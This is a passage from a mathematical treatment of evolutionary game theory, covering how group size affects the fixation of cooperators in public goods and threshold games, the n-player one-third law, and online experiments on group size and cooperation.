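Adding a member multiplies the pivotal probability by n(1 − x)/(n − θ + 1). This factor is above 1 when n is below (θ − 1)/x, so the probability rises with group size up to about that point and then falls. With a threshold of three and a quarter of the population cooperating, it is 0.06 in groups of three, 0.31 in groups of eight or nine and 0.08 in groups of twenty. A third contribution matters in a group of three only if both co-players contribute, while in a group of twenty nearly five of the other nineteen contribute on average, so another contribution is usually unnecessary. The only exception is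 the volunteer's dilemma (θ = 1), where the probability always falls with group size because each extra member makes it less likely that nobody else contributes.

These are the resulting values of γ in a large population for B = 8, c = 1 and w = 1:

| Group size n | 10% cooperators | 25% cooperators | 50% cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
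| 20 | 0.28 | 1.43 | 2.71 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 2.69 | 2.72 |

In every column the ratio falls and then rises as groups get larger, but it reaches its minimum at a larger group size when cooperators are rarer. Of these sizes, twenty is the best for cooperators when they make up 10% of the population and nearly the worst when they make up half. No single group size is best throughout a lineage's growth, and ρ_C depends on the ratios at every stage.

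The best group size also depends on the kind of benefit. If a fixed total benefit is divided among the members and 25% of players are cooperators, the expected return from contributing peaks in groups of six instead of eight or nine.

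## The one-third law for larger groups

The transition ratios at every stage of a lineage's growth affect ρ_C, but the early ones have more effect. Under weak selection, the weight of each stage has a simple form, which gives a test of whether selection favours a lone cooperator. In large populations, the test depends only on the gain sequence.

The first version of the test covered two-player coordination games, where a player loses by cooperating with a defector (d_0 < 0) and gains by cooperating with a cooperator (d_1 > 0). In a very large population, cooperators do better than defectors only when their share exceeds

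x* = −d_0/(d_1 − d_0)

This unstable equilibrium, x*, is the invasion barrier. In 2004, Martin Nowak and three colleagues published the one-third law: in a large population under weak selection, ρ_C is above 1/N if x* is below 1/3, and below 1/N if x* is above 1/3. For example, if d_0 is −1 and d_1 is 3, the barrier is 25% and selection favours the cooperator's takeover. If d_1 is instead 1.5, the barrier is 40% and selection opposes the takeover.

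A lone cooperator in a large population starts far below either barrier. But under weak selection, its lineage grows or shrinks almost entirely by chance, and some lineages drift past the barrier. The effect of selection on the chance of fixation therefore depends on its total effect along the way.

### Where the third comes from

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) explained the figure of one-third in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* by counting how often a mutant lineage visits each size. They used a neutral lineage because weak selection hardly changes these counts. Starting from one mutant, the Moran process spends N/i steps on average with i mutants. Most of the steps at small i change nothing, because a resident's offspring replaces another resident. The average number of steps that do change the number of mutants is 2(N − i)/N. In a population of 100, that is 1.98 steps at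 one mutant, 1 at 50 mutants and 0.02 at 99.

With these weights, a player's opponents are mutants one third of the time and residents two thirds of the time. For a two-player game in a large population, the payoff difference is linear in the mutants' share, so its average over the visits equals its value at the average share, 1/3.

These counts include lineages that die out, which is necessary because those lineages produce the extra weight on small numbers. In a population of 100, 99 of every 100 neutral lineages die out, mostly while still small. Among neutral lineages that take over, the expected number of changes from i mutants is 2i(N − i)/N, which in this population is the same for 10 mutants as for 90. Successful lineages therefore change in number as often, on average, when common as when rare.

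### From the barrier to the gain sequence

The same weights appear in the fixation formula. When w is close to 0, each ratio γ_i is about 1 − wΔπ(i), and a product of ratios is about 1 minus w times the sum of the payoff differences in it. The difference Δπ(i) appears in every product that reaches at least as far as i, and there are N − i of those. The denominator of ρ_C is therefore about N − wΣ(N − i)Δπ(i), which gives

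ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) Σ_i (N − i)Δπ(i)

with i running from 1 to N − 1.

In a large population, g(x) can replace Δπ(i), and the sum becomes N² times the integral of (1 − x)g(x). The gain d_k enters g(x) with the probability that exactly k co-players cooperate, so its weight in the integral is

∫₀¹ (n−1 choose k) x^k (1 − x)^(n−k) dx = (n − k)/(n(n + 1))

Adding up the gains gives

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + [w/(n(n + 1))] Σ_k (n − k)d_k

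Selection therefore favours a lone cooperator's takeover if

n d_0 + (n − 1)d_1 + ... + d_(n−1) > 0

This n-player form of the law first appeared in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (Kurokawa and Ihara, 2009) and then in Gokhale and Traulsen (2010). For two players it becomes 2d_0 + d_1 > 0, which rearranges to x* < 1/3. For groups of five the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a cooperator's gain or loss among four defectors counts five times as much as its gain or loss among four cooperators.

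One third does not disappear from the general rule. Averaged with these weights, the number of cooperating co-players is (n − 1)/3, or one third of all co-players. If the gains change in equal steps, g(x) is a straight line and the sign of g(1/3) still settles the matter, whatever the group size. If they do not, the barrier's position is not enough. These three invented games for groups of three all have d_0 = −1:

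| Gains d_0, d_1, d_2 | Invasion barrier x* | 3d_0 + 2d_1 + d_2 | Selection on a lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0.25, 1.5 | 0.40 | −1 | Opposes takeover |
| −1, −1, 5.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Favours takeover |
| −1, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.30 | −0.12 | Opposes takeover |

The first two games have the same barrier but opposite outcomes. In the second, cooperators gain enough when common to make up for their losses when rare. In the third, the barrier is below one third, but the cooperators' advantage above it levels off too soon to make up for their losses below it.

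This also affects how an experimenter could use the law. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that estimating ρ_C directly means repeating an invasion on the order of N times. For a pairwise game, the experimenter would only need to measure the fitness of both types in a large population with one third cooperators. For a group game, they would have to measure fitness over the whole range of cooperator shares. According to Ohtsuki and colleagues, the quantity to average is the growth rate of the mutant's share, which is proportional to (1 − x)g(x).

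### The exact rule for a finite population

Replacing the sum with an integral is safe only in large populations. For any population size, Gokhale and Traulsen's rule is that, under weak selection, ρ_C exceeds 1/N when

Σ_k [(n − k)(N + 1) − (n + 1)]a_k > Σ_k (n − k)(N + 1)b_k − n(n + 1)b_0

The gains alone no longer decide the outcome, because a_k and b_k have different weights. An equivalent form is easier to interpret. It comes from a Japanese-language paper by Kurokawa and Ihara (2016), *有限集団における社会行動の固定確率*, and in the present notation it is

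(N − n) Σ_k (n − k)d_k > (n + 1) Σ_k (n − 1 − k)(b_(k+1) − a_k)

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 on the left and from 0 to n − 2 on the right. The left side contains the gains from switching, and the right side contains the temptation within mixed groups. When the whole population plays as one group, the left side is zero. The payoffs in uniform groups, a_(n−1) and b_0, then have no influence, because a group made up of one type contains nobody to compete with.

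If everyone receives the same benefit from a public good and each contributor pays c, the right side is cn(n − 1)(n + 1)/2. In the linear game, this again gives r > n(N − 1)/(N − n). In the three-player example from the first section, with gains of −1, 4 and −1, the rule is 4(N − 3) > 12, so selection favours a lone cooperator in populations of seven or more. With w = 1, however, the full formula gives ρ_C = 0.136 at N = 7, slightly below the neutral value of 0.143, and selection first favours the cooperator at N = 8.

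Stronger selection can only make the exact weak-selection test harder to pass. With exponential fitness, each product in the denominator of ρ_C has the form exp(−y), which is never less than its weak-selection approximation, 1 − y. The true denominator is therefore never smaller than the approximate one, so a cooperator that fails the test does no better than a neutral mutant at any w. A cooperator that passes can still fail to beat a neutral mutant under stronger selection, as in the three-player example at N = 30 with w = 1.

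### Reciprocators in larger groups

Kurokawa and Ihara developed their version of the law to answer earlier researchers who had used models without chance. Those researchers had concluded that reciprocity could not explain how cooperation starts in large groups, because the barrier that reciprocators must cross rises quickly with group size.

Suppose groups play a linear public goods game for T rounds on average. The reciprocators are like those in the earlier repeated game, but they continue only if every member contributed in the round before. Unless all n members are reciprocators, contributions stop after the first round, and reciprocating has cost the player c(1 − r/n). If all are reciprocators, each also earns (r − 1)c in every further round. The gains are therefore

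d_k = −c(1 − r/n) for k < n − 1

d_(n−1) = (T − 1)(r − 1)c − c(1 − r/n)

In a large population, all of a player's co-players are reciprocators with probability x^(n−1), so the barrier satisfies

(x*)^(n−1) = (1 − r/n)/[(T − 1)(r − 1)]

The first-round loss appears in every gain, with weights that add up to n(n + 1)/2. The reward for continued cooperation appears only in the last gain, with a weight of 1. Selection therefore favours a lone reciprocator's takeover if

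x* < {2/[n(n + 1)]}^(1/(n−1))

In Kurokawa and Ihara's generalized law, the bound is 0.33 for pairs, 0.41 for groups of three, 0.51 for groups of five and 0.64 for groups of ten. It approaches 1 as groups grow.

The bound loosens as groups grow, but the barrier also rises, so cooperation does not necessarily become easier. With r = 1.5 and T = 11, the calculated barrier is 5% for pairs, 32% for groups of three, 50% for groups of four and 61% for groups of five. The barrier exceeds the bound from groups of four onward, so selection favours reciprocators only in pairs and groups of three.

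The effect of group size is clearer when the rule is written in terms of the number of rounds:

T − 1 > (n − r)(n + 1)/[2(r − 1)]

If r stays fixed, the right side rises with n, so the condition is harder to meet in larger groups. With r = 1.5, pairs need more than 1.5 rounds after the first, groups of five more than 21 and groups of ten more than 93.

Kurokawa and Ihara nevertheless found that larger groups can help cooperation "under certain conditions". One such condition is that r grows with group size, so that each contribution always returns the same amount to every member. The table gives calculated values for a return of 0.6 per member (r = 0.6n), with c = 1. The last three columns assume T = 5, meaning four rounds after the first.

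| Group size n | T − 1 must exceed | Barrier x* | Bound on x* | (ρ_C − 1/N)/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.65 | 0.64 | −0.018 |

Groups of four need the fewest rounds. Reciprocators in a pair earn only 0.2 each per round, which barely offsets the risk of meeting a defector. In a group of ten reciprocators, each earns 5 per round, but such groups rarely form while reciprocators are a minority.

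If the return per member is s, the number of rounds needed is lowest when the group size is near n = (1 + √(1 + s))/s, which is 3.8 for s = 0.6 and 7.1 for s = 0.3. For any s between 0.5 and 1, groups of three need fewer rounds than pairs. Larger groups therefore help only up to a point, and this help depends on a public good whose benefit to each member does not shrink as more people share it.

These reciprocators are also as strict as possible, since one defector makes them all stop. The rule applies to more tolerant ones too. In the earlier game for groups of five (r = 3, c = 1 and ten further rounds), where reciprocators continue if at least m members contributed, the weighted sum of gains is 14 for m = 5, 18 for m = 4, 6 for m = 3 and −22 for m = 2. Tolerating one defector is best for a lone reciprocator's lineage, because a reciprocator then needs only three reciprocating co-players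 to keep cooperation going. Tolerating three makes the sum negative, because defectors can then exploit even small clusters of reciprocators for eleven rounds.

### Comparing cooperators with defectors

The other standard for success is whether ρ_C exceeds ρ_D. In a large population, Gokhale and Traulsen's condition for this is

Σ_k a_k > Σ_k b_k

or simply that the gains add up to more than zero. All stages count equally here, because ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of all the transition ratios. With exponential fitness the condition holds at any selection intensity. Its exact form for a finite population is

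N Σ_k a_k − n a_(n−1) > N Σ_k b_k − n b_0

For two players in a large population, the condition is d_0 + d_1 > 0. In a coordination game, this means that x* is below 1/2. Economists call such a strategy risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. The strategy with the higher fixation probability then also wins from more than half of the possible starting shares in an infinite population.

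This link does not hold in larger groups. For the strict reciprocators, ρ_C exceeds ρ_D when (x*)^(n−1) is below 1/n, so x* must be below 0.58 in groups of three, 0.67 in groups of five and 0.77 in groups of ten. In groups of ten, reciprocators can therefore be more likely to take over than defectors even if they are at a disadvantage until they make up three quarters of the population.

The effect of group size also depends on which standard is used. For ρ_C to exceed ρ_D, T − 1 must exceed (n − r)/(r − 1). With r = 0.6n, this threshold is 4 for pairs, 1.5 for groups of three, 1 for groups of five and 0.8 for groups of ten, so every increase in group size makes the condition easier to meet. With five rounds and groups of ten, a lone reciprocator is less likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant, but a lone defector among reciprocators is even less likely to do so. If mutations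 are rare and equally frequent in both directions, the population would spend most of its time with reciprocators only.

A lone defector's own comparison with 1/N uses the cooperator's weights in reverse order. Under weak selection in a large population, ρ_D exceeds 1/N if

d_0 + 2d_1 + ... + n d_(n−1) < 0

If the gains have a positive sum but fail the cooperator's weighted test, both fixation probabilities are below 1/N. Both are above 1/N if the sum is negative but the gains pass the test. Gokhale and Traulsen mistakenly write that this second case cannot occur in a two-player game. With gains of 1 and −1.5, the cooperator's test gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the defector's gives 1 − 3 = −2, so selection favours a lone mutant of either type. As in the hawk-dove game, each type does better while rare.

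### Which populations follow the law

The derivation used the Moran process, but many species reproduce differently. In the Wright–Fisher process, another standard model, a new generation replaces the whole population at once. *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution* (Lessard, 2011) showed that the n-player rule holds for both and for a much wider class of processes.

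Lessard's method traces ancestry backwards. When two individuals have the same parent in the previous time step, their lines of descent merge. The law holds if, as the population size N grows, the probability that two randomly chosen individuals share a parent tends to zero, and the probability that three do tends to zero faster. Lines of descent in a large population then merge only two at a time, a pattern known as the Kingman coalescent. Lessard also assumes that, without selection, all individuals have the same prospects of leaving offspring.

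This view of ancestry gives another explanation of the weights n − k. A sample of n + 1 individuals consists of a player, its n − 1 co-players, and a rival with whom the player competes to reproduce. Over the history of a neutral mutant lineage, the expected time during which exactly j of the sampled individuals are mutants is proportional to 1/j. Lessard found it "rather surprising" that the number of non-mutants in the sample makes no difference. The gain d_k matters when the sample contains k + 1 mutants, including the player but not the rival. Given k + 1 mutants, the probability of this is (k + 1)(n − k)/(n(n + 1)). Multiplying by the expected time, which is proportional to 1/(k + 1), gives a weight proportional to n − k.

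The reproduction process affects how far selection moves ρ_C from 1/N, but not in which direction. By Lessard's formula, the same payoffs and selection intensity move ρ_C twice as far in a Wright–Fisher population as in a Moran population. *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift* (Pfaffelhuber and Vogt, 2012) gives two further proofs of the one-third law for two players, also by following lines of descent.

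The law can fail when a few individuals leave a large share of all offspring, because many lines of descent then merge at once. Lessard considers such skew unlikely in most real situations. In the extreme case where one parent's offspring always replace the entire population, a mutant lineage would go straight from one member to none or to all N. Only d_0 would then matter in a large population, so no cooperator that loses when alone among defectors could pass the test. Less extreme skew should also work against cooperation, and Lessard concluded in 2007 that cooperation is less likely to evolve in populations with highly skewed family sizes.

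The rule also depends on how behaviour responds to payoffs. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) treats the one-third law as well established for processes with a linear response to small payoff differences, and discusses other processes that violate it. If people copied one another with a bias proportional to the cube of the payoff difference, small differences near the barrier would have almost no effect, and large differences far from it would matter much more. The critical barrier for a two-player coordination game would then be about 0.38 instead of 1/3.

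## How group size changes the chances of cooperation

The weak-selection rule makes it possible to compare group sizes directly. Suppose a public good is worth v to every member of a group if at least θ members contribute, at a cost of c each, and that v, c and θ stay the same as groups grow. A player gains v − c by making the contribution that completes the threshold, and loses c by contributing in any other case. With these gains, the exact rule for a finite population is that selection favours a lone cooperator's takeover if

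v/c > n(n + 1)(N − 1) / [2(n − θ + 1)(N − n)]

The lower this bound, the less valuable the good has to be for cooperation to spread. In a large population, (N − 1)/(N − n) is close to 1, so the bound is approximately n(n + 1)/[2(n − θ + 1)].

### When one volunteer is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma (θ = 1), the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed (n + 1)/2 in a large population. This bound is 1.5 for pairs, 3 for groups of five and 5.5 for groups of ten, so larger groups always make cooperation harder. The bound rises faster with group size in a small population. With N = 20, it is 1.6, 3.8 and 10.5 for the same group sizes.

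A lone volunteer among defectors gains v − c whatever the size of its group, but its descendants increasingly meet one another. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* treats the cost as wasted when too many individuals volunteer.

In groups of five, if a contribution costs c = 1 and brings in v = 2 when nobody else contributes, the first volunteer gains 1, but selection opposes volunteers taking over the population. The chance that nobody else in a group of n contributes is 2/(n + 1), averaged over the sizes that a neutral lineage passes through, with the weights from the one-third law. In groups of five this chance is one third, so a contribution brings in 0.67 on average, less than its cost of 1.

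### When several contributors are needed

If more than one contributor is needed, a larger group can help. The same weights give the probability that a player's co-players include too few contributors, exactly enough for one more to complete the threshold, or enough already. These are the calculated values for a threshold of three:

| Group size n | Too few (0 or 1) | Exactly two | Enough already (3 or more) | v/c must exceed, large population | v/c must exceed, N = 20 |
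|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 6 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 5 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 5 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 52.4% | 19.0% | 28.6% | 5.25 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 34.5% | 14.5% | 50.9% | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 18.6% | 8.6% | 72.9% | 11.7 | No value is enough |

As when the share of cooperators is fixed, a contribution usually makes no difference in small groups because too few others contribute, and in large groups because enough others already do. The bound for a large population is 1 divided by the probability in the "exactly two" column, so it falls and then rises as group size increases.

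For any threshold θ of two or more, the bound in a large population is lowest, at 2θ − 1, when the group size n is 2θ − 2 or 2θ − 1. A good that needs ten contributors must therefore be worth more than 19 times the cost even at the best group sizes, 18 and 19. These groups are smaller than the average share of cooperators would suggest. On average, one third of a neutral lineage's co-players are cooperators. If the share were always one third, a player's contribution to a good that needs three contributors would most often be pivotal in groups of six or seven. Because the share varies, the best group size across all shares is four or five.

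A small population favours smaller groups. Each added member makes it more likely that a cooperator shares its group with the defectors it competes against, which is the effect of the factor (N − n)/(N − 1). Moving from groups of n to groups of n + 1 lowers the bound only if

(2θ − 2 − n)(N − n) > n(n − θ + 2)

For a threshold of three, groups of four are best in populations of ten or more. In populations of fewer than nine, groups of three are best, although every member must then contribute. For a threshold of ten in a population of 50, the best size is 15 or 16 instead of 18 or 19.

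Bacteria that make crystal toxins may be a biological parallel, since these toxins work only above a threshold. *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* reports that individual bacteria invest most in the toxin at intermediate group sizes. However, high production per cell does not by itself mean that a lone producer is likely to take over.

### Other standards and stronger selection

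The best group size for cooperation depends on how success is measured. For a cooperator to be more likely to take over than a defector, v/c must exceed n(N − 1)/(N − n), which approaches n as the population grows. This condition does not depend on the threshold, and it is harder to meet in larger groups. With the strict reciprocators considered earlier, larger groups had the opposite effect on this comparison.

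Suppose v = 5.5, c = 1 and θ = 3 in a large population. In groups of three, a cooperator is more likely to take over than a defector, but both are less likely to do so than a neutral mutant. In groups of four or five, a cooperator is more likely to take over than either a defector or a neutral mutant. In groups of six, a cooperator is still more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, but less likely than a defector.

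Stronger selection can also change the ranking of group sizes. In the example game from the first section (v = 5, c = 1, θ = 2), a population of ten has weak-selection bounds of 3.4 for pairs, 3.9 for groups of three and exactly 5 for groups of four, so weak selection helps cooperators most in pairs. At w = 1, however, groups of three gave the highest ρ_C, because cooperators are at less of a disadvantage early on than in pairs, and early disadvantages matter more under strong selection.

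The figure of 2θ − 2 or 2θ − 1 also appears under a different kind of learning. In *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014), players judge their payoff against a level they aspire to, not against what others earn. Nobody copies anyone, so neither type takes over permanently, and the measure of success is whether cooperators make up more than half of the population on average. Under weak selection they do if

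Σ_k (n−1 choose k) d_k > 0

In the paper's simulations, the result also appears to hold under stronger selection and in both small and large populations. For the threshold good, the condition becomes v/c > 2^(n−1)/(n−1 choose θ−1). With θ = 3, this bound is 4, 2.7, 2.7, 3.2 and 14.2 in groups of three, four, five, six and ten. The best group sizes are the same as before, but large groups do much worse. The condition weights the gains as if each co-player contributed with probability one half, and in a group of ten it is then rare for exactly two of the nine others to contribute.

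### Larger groups lower every equilibrium

Most research on group size examines which mixtures of cooperators and defectors can persist in infinite populations. For games in which a_k and b_k do not depend directly on n, Peña and Nöldeke proved that the share of cooperators falls at every interior equilibrium as groups grow, provided the number of these equilibria stays the same.

The proof starts by comparing groups of n with groups of n + 1. The extra co-player cooperates with probability x, and when it does, the gain from switching changes from d_k to d_(k+1). The average change in the gain is therefore x times the average of d_(k+1) − d_k. By the earlier formula for the slope of g, that average is the slope for groups of n + 1 divided by n. Writing g_n for the payoff difference in groups of n, this gives

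g_n(x) = g_(n+1)(x) − (x/n) g′_(n+1)(x)

At a stable equilibrium for groups of n + 1, g_(n+1) is zero and its slope is negative, so g_n is positive. In groups of n, cooperators would still be ahead at that share of cooperators and would keep spreading. At an unstable equilibrium the slope is positive, so g_n is negative and cooperators in groups of n would still be behind. In both cases, the corresponding equilibrium for groups of n lies at a higher share.

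A larger group leaves fewer cooperators in the population if the equilibrium is stable, but lowers the barrier that cooperators must cross if it is unstable. A volunteer's dilemma has only a stable interior equilibrium, so larger groups reduce cooperation. With v = 5 and c = 1, the stable share of volunteers is 80% in pairs, 33% in groups of five and 16% in groups of ten. If the gains change sign once from negative to positive, the only interior equilibrium is unstable, so larger groups help cooperation.

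Peña and Nöldeke link the two effects to different animal behaviours. Animals in larger groups often spend less time watching for predators, as expected if one more lookout adds little when others are already watching. Bark beetles, by contrast, must attack a tree in large numbers to overcome its defences, so each beetle's contribution can be worth more when others contribute too.

Both effects appear when a threshold good needs more than one contributor but not the whole group. The table uses one of Peña and Nöldeke's examples, with v = 5, c = 1 and θ = 3. The equilibria and the effect on takeover are for a large population.

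| Group size n | Barrier | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that produce the good at the stable share | (ρ_C − 1/N)/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 100% | 100% | −0.083 |
| 4 | 31% | 92% | 97% | 0 |
| 5 | 24% | 76% | 91% | 0 |
| 6 | 20% | 63% | 86% | −0.024 |
| 10 | 11% | 36% | 77% | −0.136 |
| 20 | 6% | 17% | 70% | −0.286 |

As groups get larger, the barrier to cooperation falls steadily, but a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population rises only up to groups of four. In groups of ten, the barrier is 11%, far below one third, yet selection opposes takeover. This is because cooperators are at a disadvantage again once they exceed 36% of the population, and they must pass through all the remaining states to reach fixation. A low barrier makes it easier for cooperation to gain a foothold but does not ensure that it replaces every defector.

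### When the equilibria disappear

Adding a member can also remove both equilibria at once. Peña and Nöldeke's example is a threshold good with c = 1, v = 2.8 and θ = 4. Cooperators are ahead only where the probability of being pivotal exceeds 1/2.8, or 0.357. In groups of five, this probability reaches 0.422 when three quarters of the population cooperate. There is a barrier at 61% and a stable equilibrium at 86%. In groups of six, it never exceeds 0.346, so both equilibria vanish and defection takes over from any starting point. (The paper's text says that the stable mixture exists in the larger groups, but its figure and its mathematical condition show that it exists in the smaller ones.)

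In groups of four, where everyone must contribute, the barrier is 71% and full cooperation is stable. Adding a fifth member lowers the barrier but introduces some defection, and adding a sixth ends cooperation. In games of this kind, the number of interior equilibria never increases with group size, and any decrease is by an even number.

*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* concludes that, if the threshold stays fixed, shrinking a group until its size equals the threshold can make it possible for cooperation to persist once it is common. Enlarging the group cannot do so. This agrees with the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that large groups find it harder to cooperate. A lone cooperator, however, does best in groups almost twice the size of the threshold when the population is large and selection is weak. In the example with v = 2.8,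 no group size is good enough for a lone cooperator, because a threshold of four requires v/c above 7 even at the best sizes.

Results for infinite populations may also not hold for finite ones. Molina and Earn (2024), in *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability*, studied a snowdrift game in which players choose how much to contribute, not just whether to. In many cases, an infinite population has an evolutionarily stable strategy that involves some cooperation, but a finite population has none, no matter how large.

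### What an extra member does to a lone cooperator

Peña and Nöldeke's identity also shows when a larger group raises ρ_C. Under weak selection in a large population, the effect on ρ_C depends on the integral of (1 − x)g_n(x). Substituting the identity and integrating by parts gives a simple condition. Moving from groups of n to groups of n + 1 helps a lone cooperator if

Σ_k (2k − n)d_k > 0

where k runs from 0 to n, because each player in the larger group has n co-players. A gain counts in favour of the larger group if more than half of these co-players cooperate and against it if fewer than half do. A cost that every contributor pays cancels out.

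For the threshold good, only the pivotal gain at k = θ − 1 remains, and the condition becomes n < 2θ − 2, as before. The general condition also covers many other goods. An extra member always helps a lone cooperator if each contribution adds more than the one before, and always hurts if each adds less. With an S-shaped benefit, an extra member can help or hurt, depending on where the benefit rises most steeply. These results assume that the benefit each member receives, such as v, does not shrink as the group grows.

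### Benefits that members must share

If a fixed total benefit V is divided among the n members, each receives V/n, so success is worth less to each member as the group grows. Peña and Nöldeke show that the share of cooperators at a stable equilibrium then falls, because a contribution is less often needed and brings in less when it is. The barrier can rise or fall, as in the earlier example of groups that divide 14 or 20.

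For a lone cooperator in a large population, weak selection now requires

V/c > n²(n + 1) / [2(n − θ + 1)]

With a threshold of three, the bound rises from 18 in groups of three to 20 in groups of four and 25 in groups of five, so a spare member no longer helps. With a threshold of four, groups of five are still slightly better than groups of four, since the bound falls from 40 to 37.5. With a threshold of ten, the best group size is 14, compared with 18 or 19 when each member's benefit stays fixed. For high thresholds, the best group size is about one and a half times the threshold instead of twice.

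Synergy can reverse the usual curve, so that cooperation does worst in medium-sized groups. In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, cooperation does well in small groups because each contributor gets back a large share of the pool, which leaves little or no social dilemma. In medium-sized groups, each contributor's share is smaller. In larger groups, the contributions reinforce one another enough to make up for the smaller share.

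The synergistic game in the earlier table of social dilemmas shows the same pattern under weak selection. If each further contribution is worth 1.3 times as much as the last (δ = 1.3), selection in a large population favours a lone cooperator only when the multiplication factor r exceeds 1.8 in pairs, 3.3 in groups of five, 3.8 in groups of eight, 3.6 in groups of ten and 2.7 in groups of fifteen. With r = 3, selection favours a lone cooperator in groups of up to four, opposes it in groups of five to thirteen and favours it again in larger groups. This result depends on the synergy continuing without limit, which is unlikely for most real goods.

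### A limit on shirkers

A threshold can also grow with the group. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, studied a public good that a group produces if at most ζ members shirk. For a given group size, this is an ordinary threshold game with θ = n − ζ, but each added member raises the threshold by one.

One example in the paper is the Arabian babbler, a songbird that lives in groups. When a sentinel spots a bird of prey, the others can hide in a thicket or fly up to join it in calling at the predator. Calling is costly and risky, but the predator is likely to leave if few birds are hiding, because they are the ones it could easily catch when they come out. Its decision therefore depends on the number of shirkers, not the number of callers. The example is an imperfect fit, since the first bird to leave the thicket runs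 the greatest risk if the predator stays.

In an infinite population, the stable share of cooperators rises with group size in this game. A larger group contains more members who might shirk, so each must shirk less often if a contribution is to remain worth its cost. At the same time, the barrier to cooperation rises. The table gives calculated values for ζ = 2 and a benefit of five times the cost:

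| Group size n | Contributors needed | Barrier | Stable share of cooperators | v/c must exceed for selection to favour a lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8% | 69% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 24% | 76% | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 80% | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 64% | 89% | 18.3 |
| 20 | 18 | 83% | 94% | 70 |

The equilibria mirror those of the game with three contributors, where a player is pivotal when exactly two others contribute. In this game, a player is pivotal when exactly two others shirk. The last column is n(n + 1)/[2(ζ + 1)], which grows roughly with the square of the group size. Larger groups therefore sustain more cooperation once it is established, but make it much harder for a lone cooperator to take over.

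If the cost is low enough, both the stable share of cooperators and the barrier approach 100% as groups grow. Peña and colleagues calculated that with a cost of one tenth of the benefit and a limit of one to four shirkers, very large groups at the stable equilibrium succeed 94% to 99% of the time. Some groups fail because the average number of shirkers per group settles at a positive value even as the share of shirkers shrinks. The average payoff at the equilibrium always falls as groups grow, so more cooperation does not make the players better off.

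At intermediate costs, the stable share of cooperators rises with group size, then drops suddenly to zero. With a limit of five shirkers and a cost of one fifth of the benefit, the share rises up to groups of 22. In larger groups, there is no stable mixture of cooperators and shirkers, and everyone shirks.

### Experiments with people

Experiments have tested whether people cooperate more in large groups, but they measure rates of cooperation, not fixation. Participants make a decision and receive money, but they do not reproduce, and in the experiments described here they cannot copy more successful players. The results therefore show how people respond to group size, which is only indirectly relevant to the evolutionary models.

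In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to play a single round of one of two games. In a public goods game, each person had 10 cents and could contribute any part of it. Each cent contributed gave every member half a cent, whether the group had four members or forty. In a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gave up 10 cents to produce 30 cents, which went to the other player in a pair or was divided equally among the ten others in a group of eleven.

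| Game | Group size | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 62 | Average contribution of 3.9 cents; 48% gave nothing |
| Public goods | 40 | 66 | Average contribution of 6.9 cents; 21% gave nothing |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 75 | 41% cooperated |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 78 | 26% cooperated |

Larger groups cooperated more in the public goods game and less in the prisoner's dilemma. The evidence is stronger for the increase (p = 0.0002) than for the decrease (p = 0.04).

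In both games, cooperating cost a player the same amount in small and large groups, which was half of each cent contributed in the public goods game and 10 cents in the prisoner's dilemma. In a large evolving population, the gains from switching would therefore also be the same, and group size would have almost no effect on selection. The participants seem to have responded to something else. If everyone contributed in the public goods game, each member received 20 cents in a group of four but two dollars in a group of forty. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation gave each player 30 cents at either size, but it required more people to cooperate in the larger group.

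Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of group size. Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015) clarify this conflict in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, partly through the choice described earlier between a fixed return to each member and a fixed multiplication factor.

For many real public goods, further contributions eventually add little. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, tested such a good with 1,195 people, again recruited online in the United States. They assigned about 100 people to each of twelve group sizes, from 3 to 100. Each cooperator added 5 cents to the payoff of everyone in the group, up to a limit of ten cooperators. A cooperator always earned 10 cents less than a defector in the same group.

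Cooperation was highest in groups of 15. The rate rose by about 1.9 percentage points per additional member from 3 to 15 members, and fell by about 0.18 points per member from 15 to 100. Both trends were statistically significant, but the researchers chose 15 as the dividing point because cooperation peaked there in their data, which makes a rise followed by a fall easier to find. A standard test for a curved relationship, using a quadratic term, was not significant.

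The gains from switching are consistent with the observed decline in cooperation in large groups, but not with the initial rise. Cooperating cost a participant 5 cents if fewer than ten others cooperated and 10 cents otherwise. With these payoffs, group size would make no difference in a large evolving population up to ten members per group, and selection against cooperators would become stronger in larger groups. Capraro and Barcelo attribute the initial rise to concern for the total benefit, which grows with every additional cooperator until there are ten.

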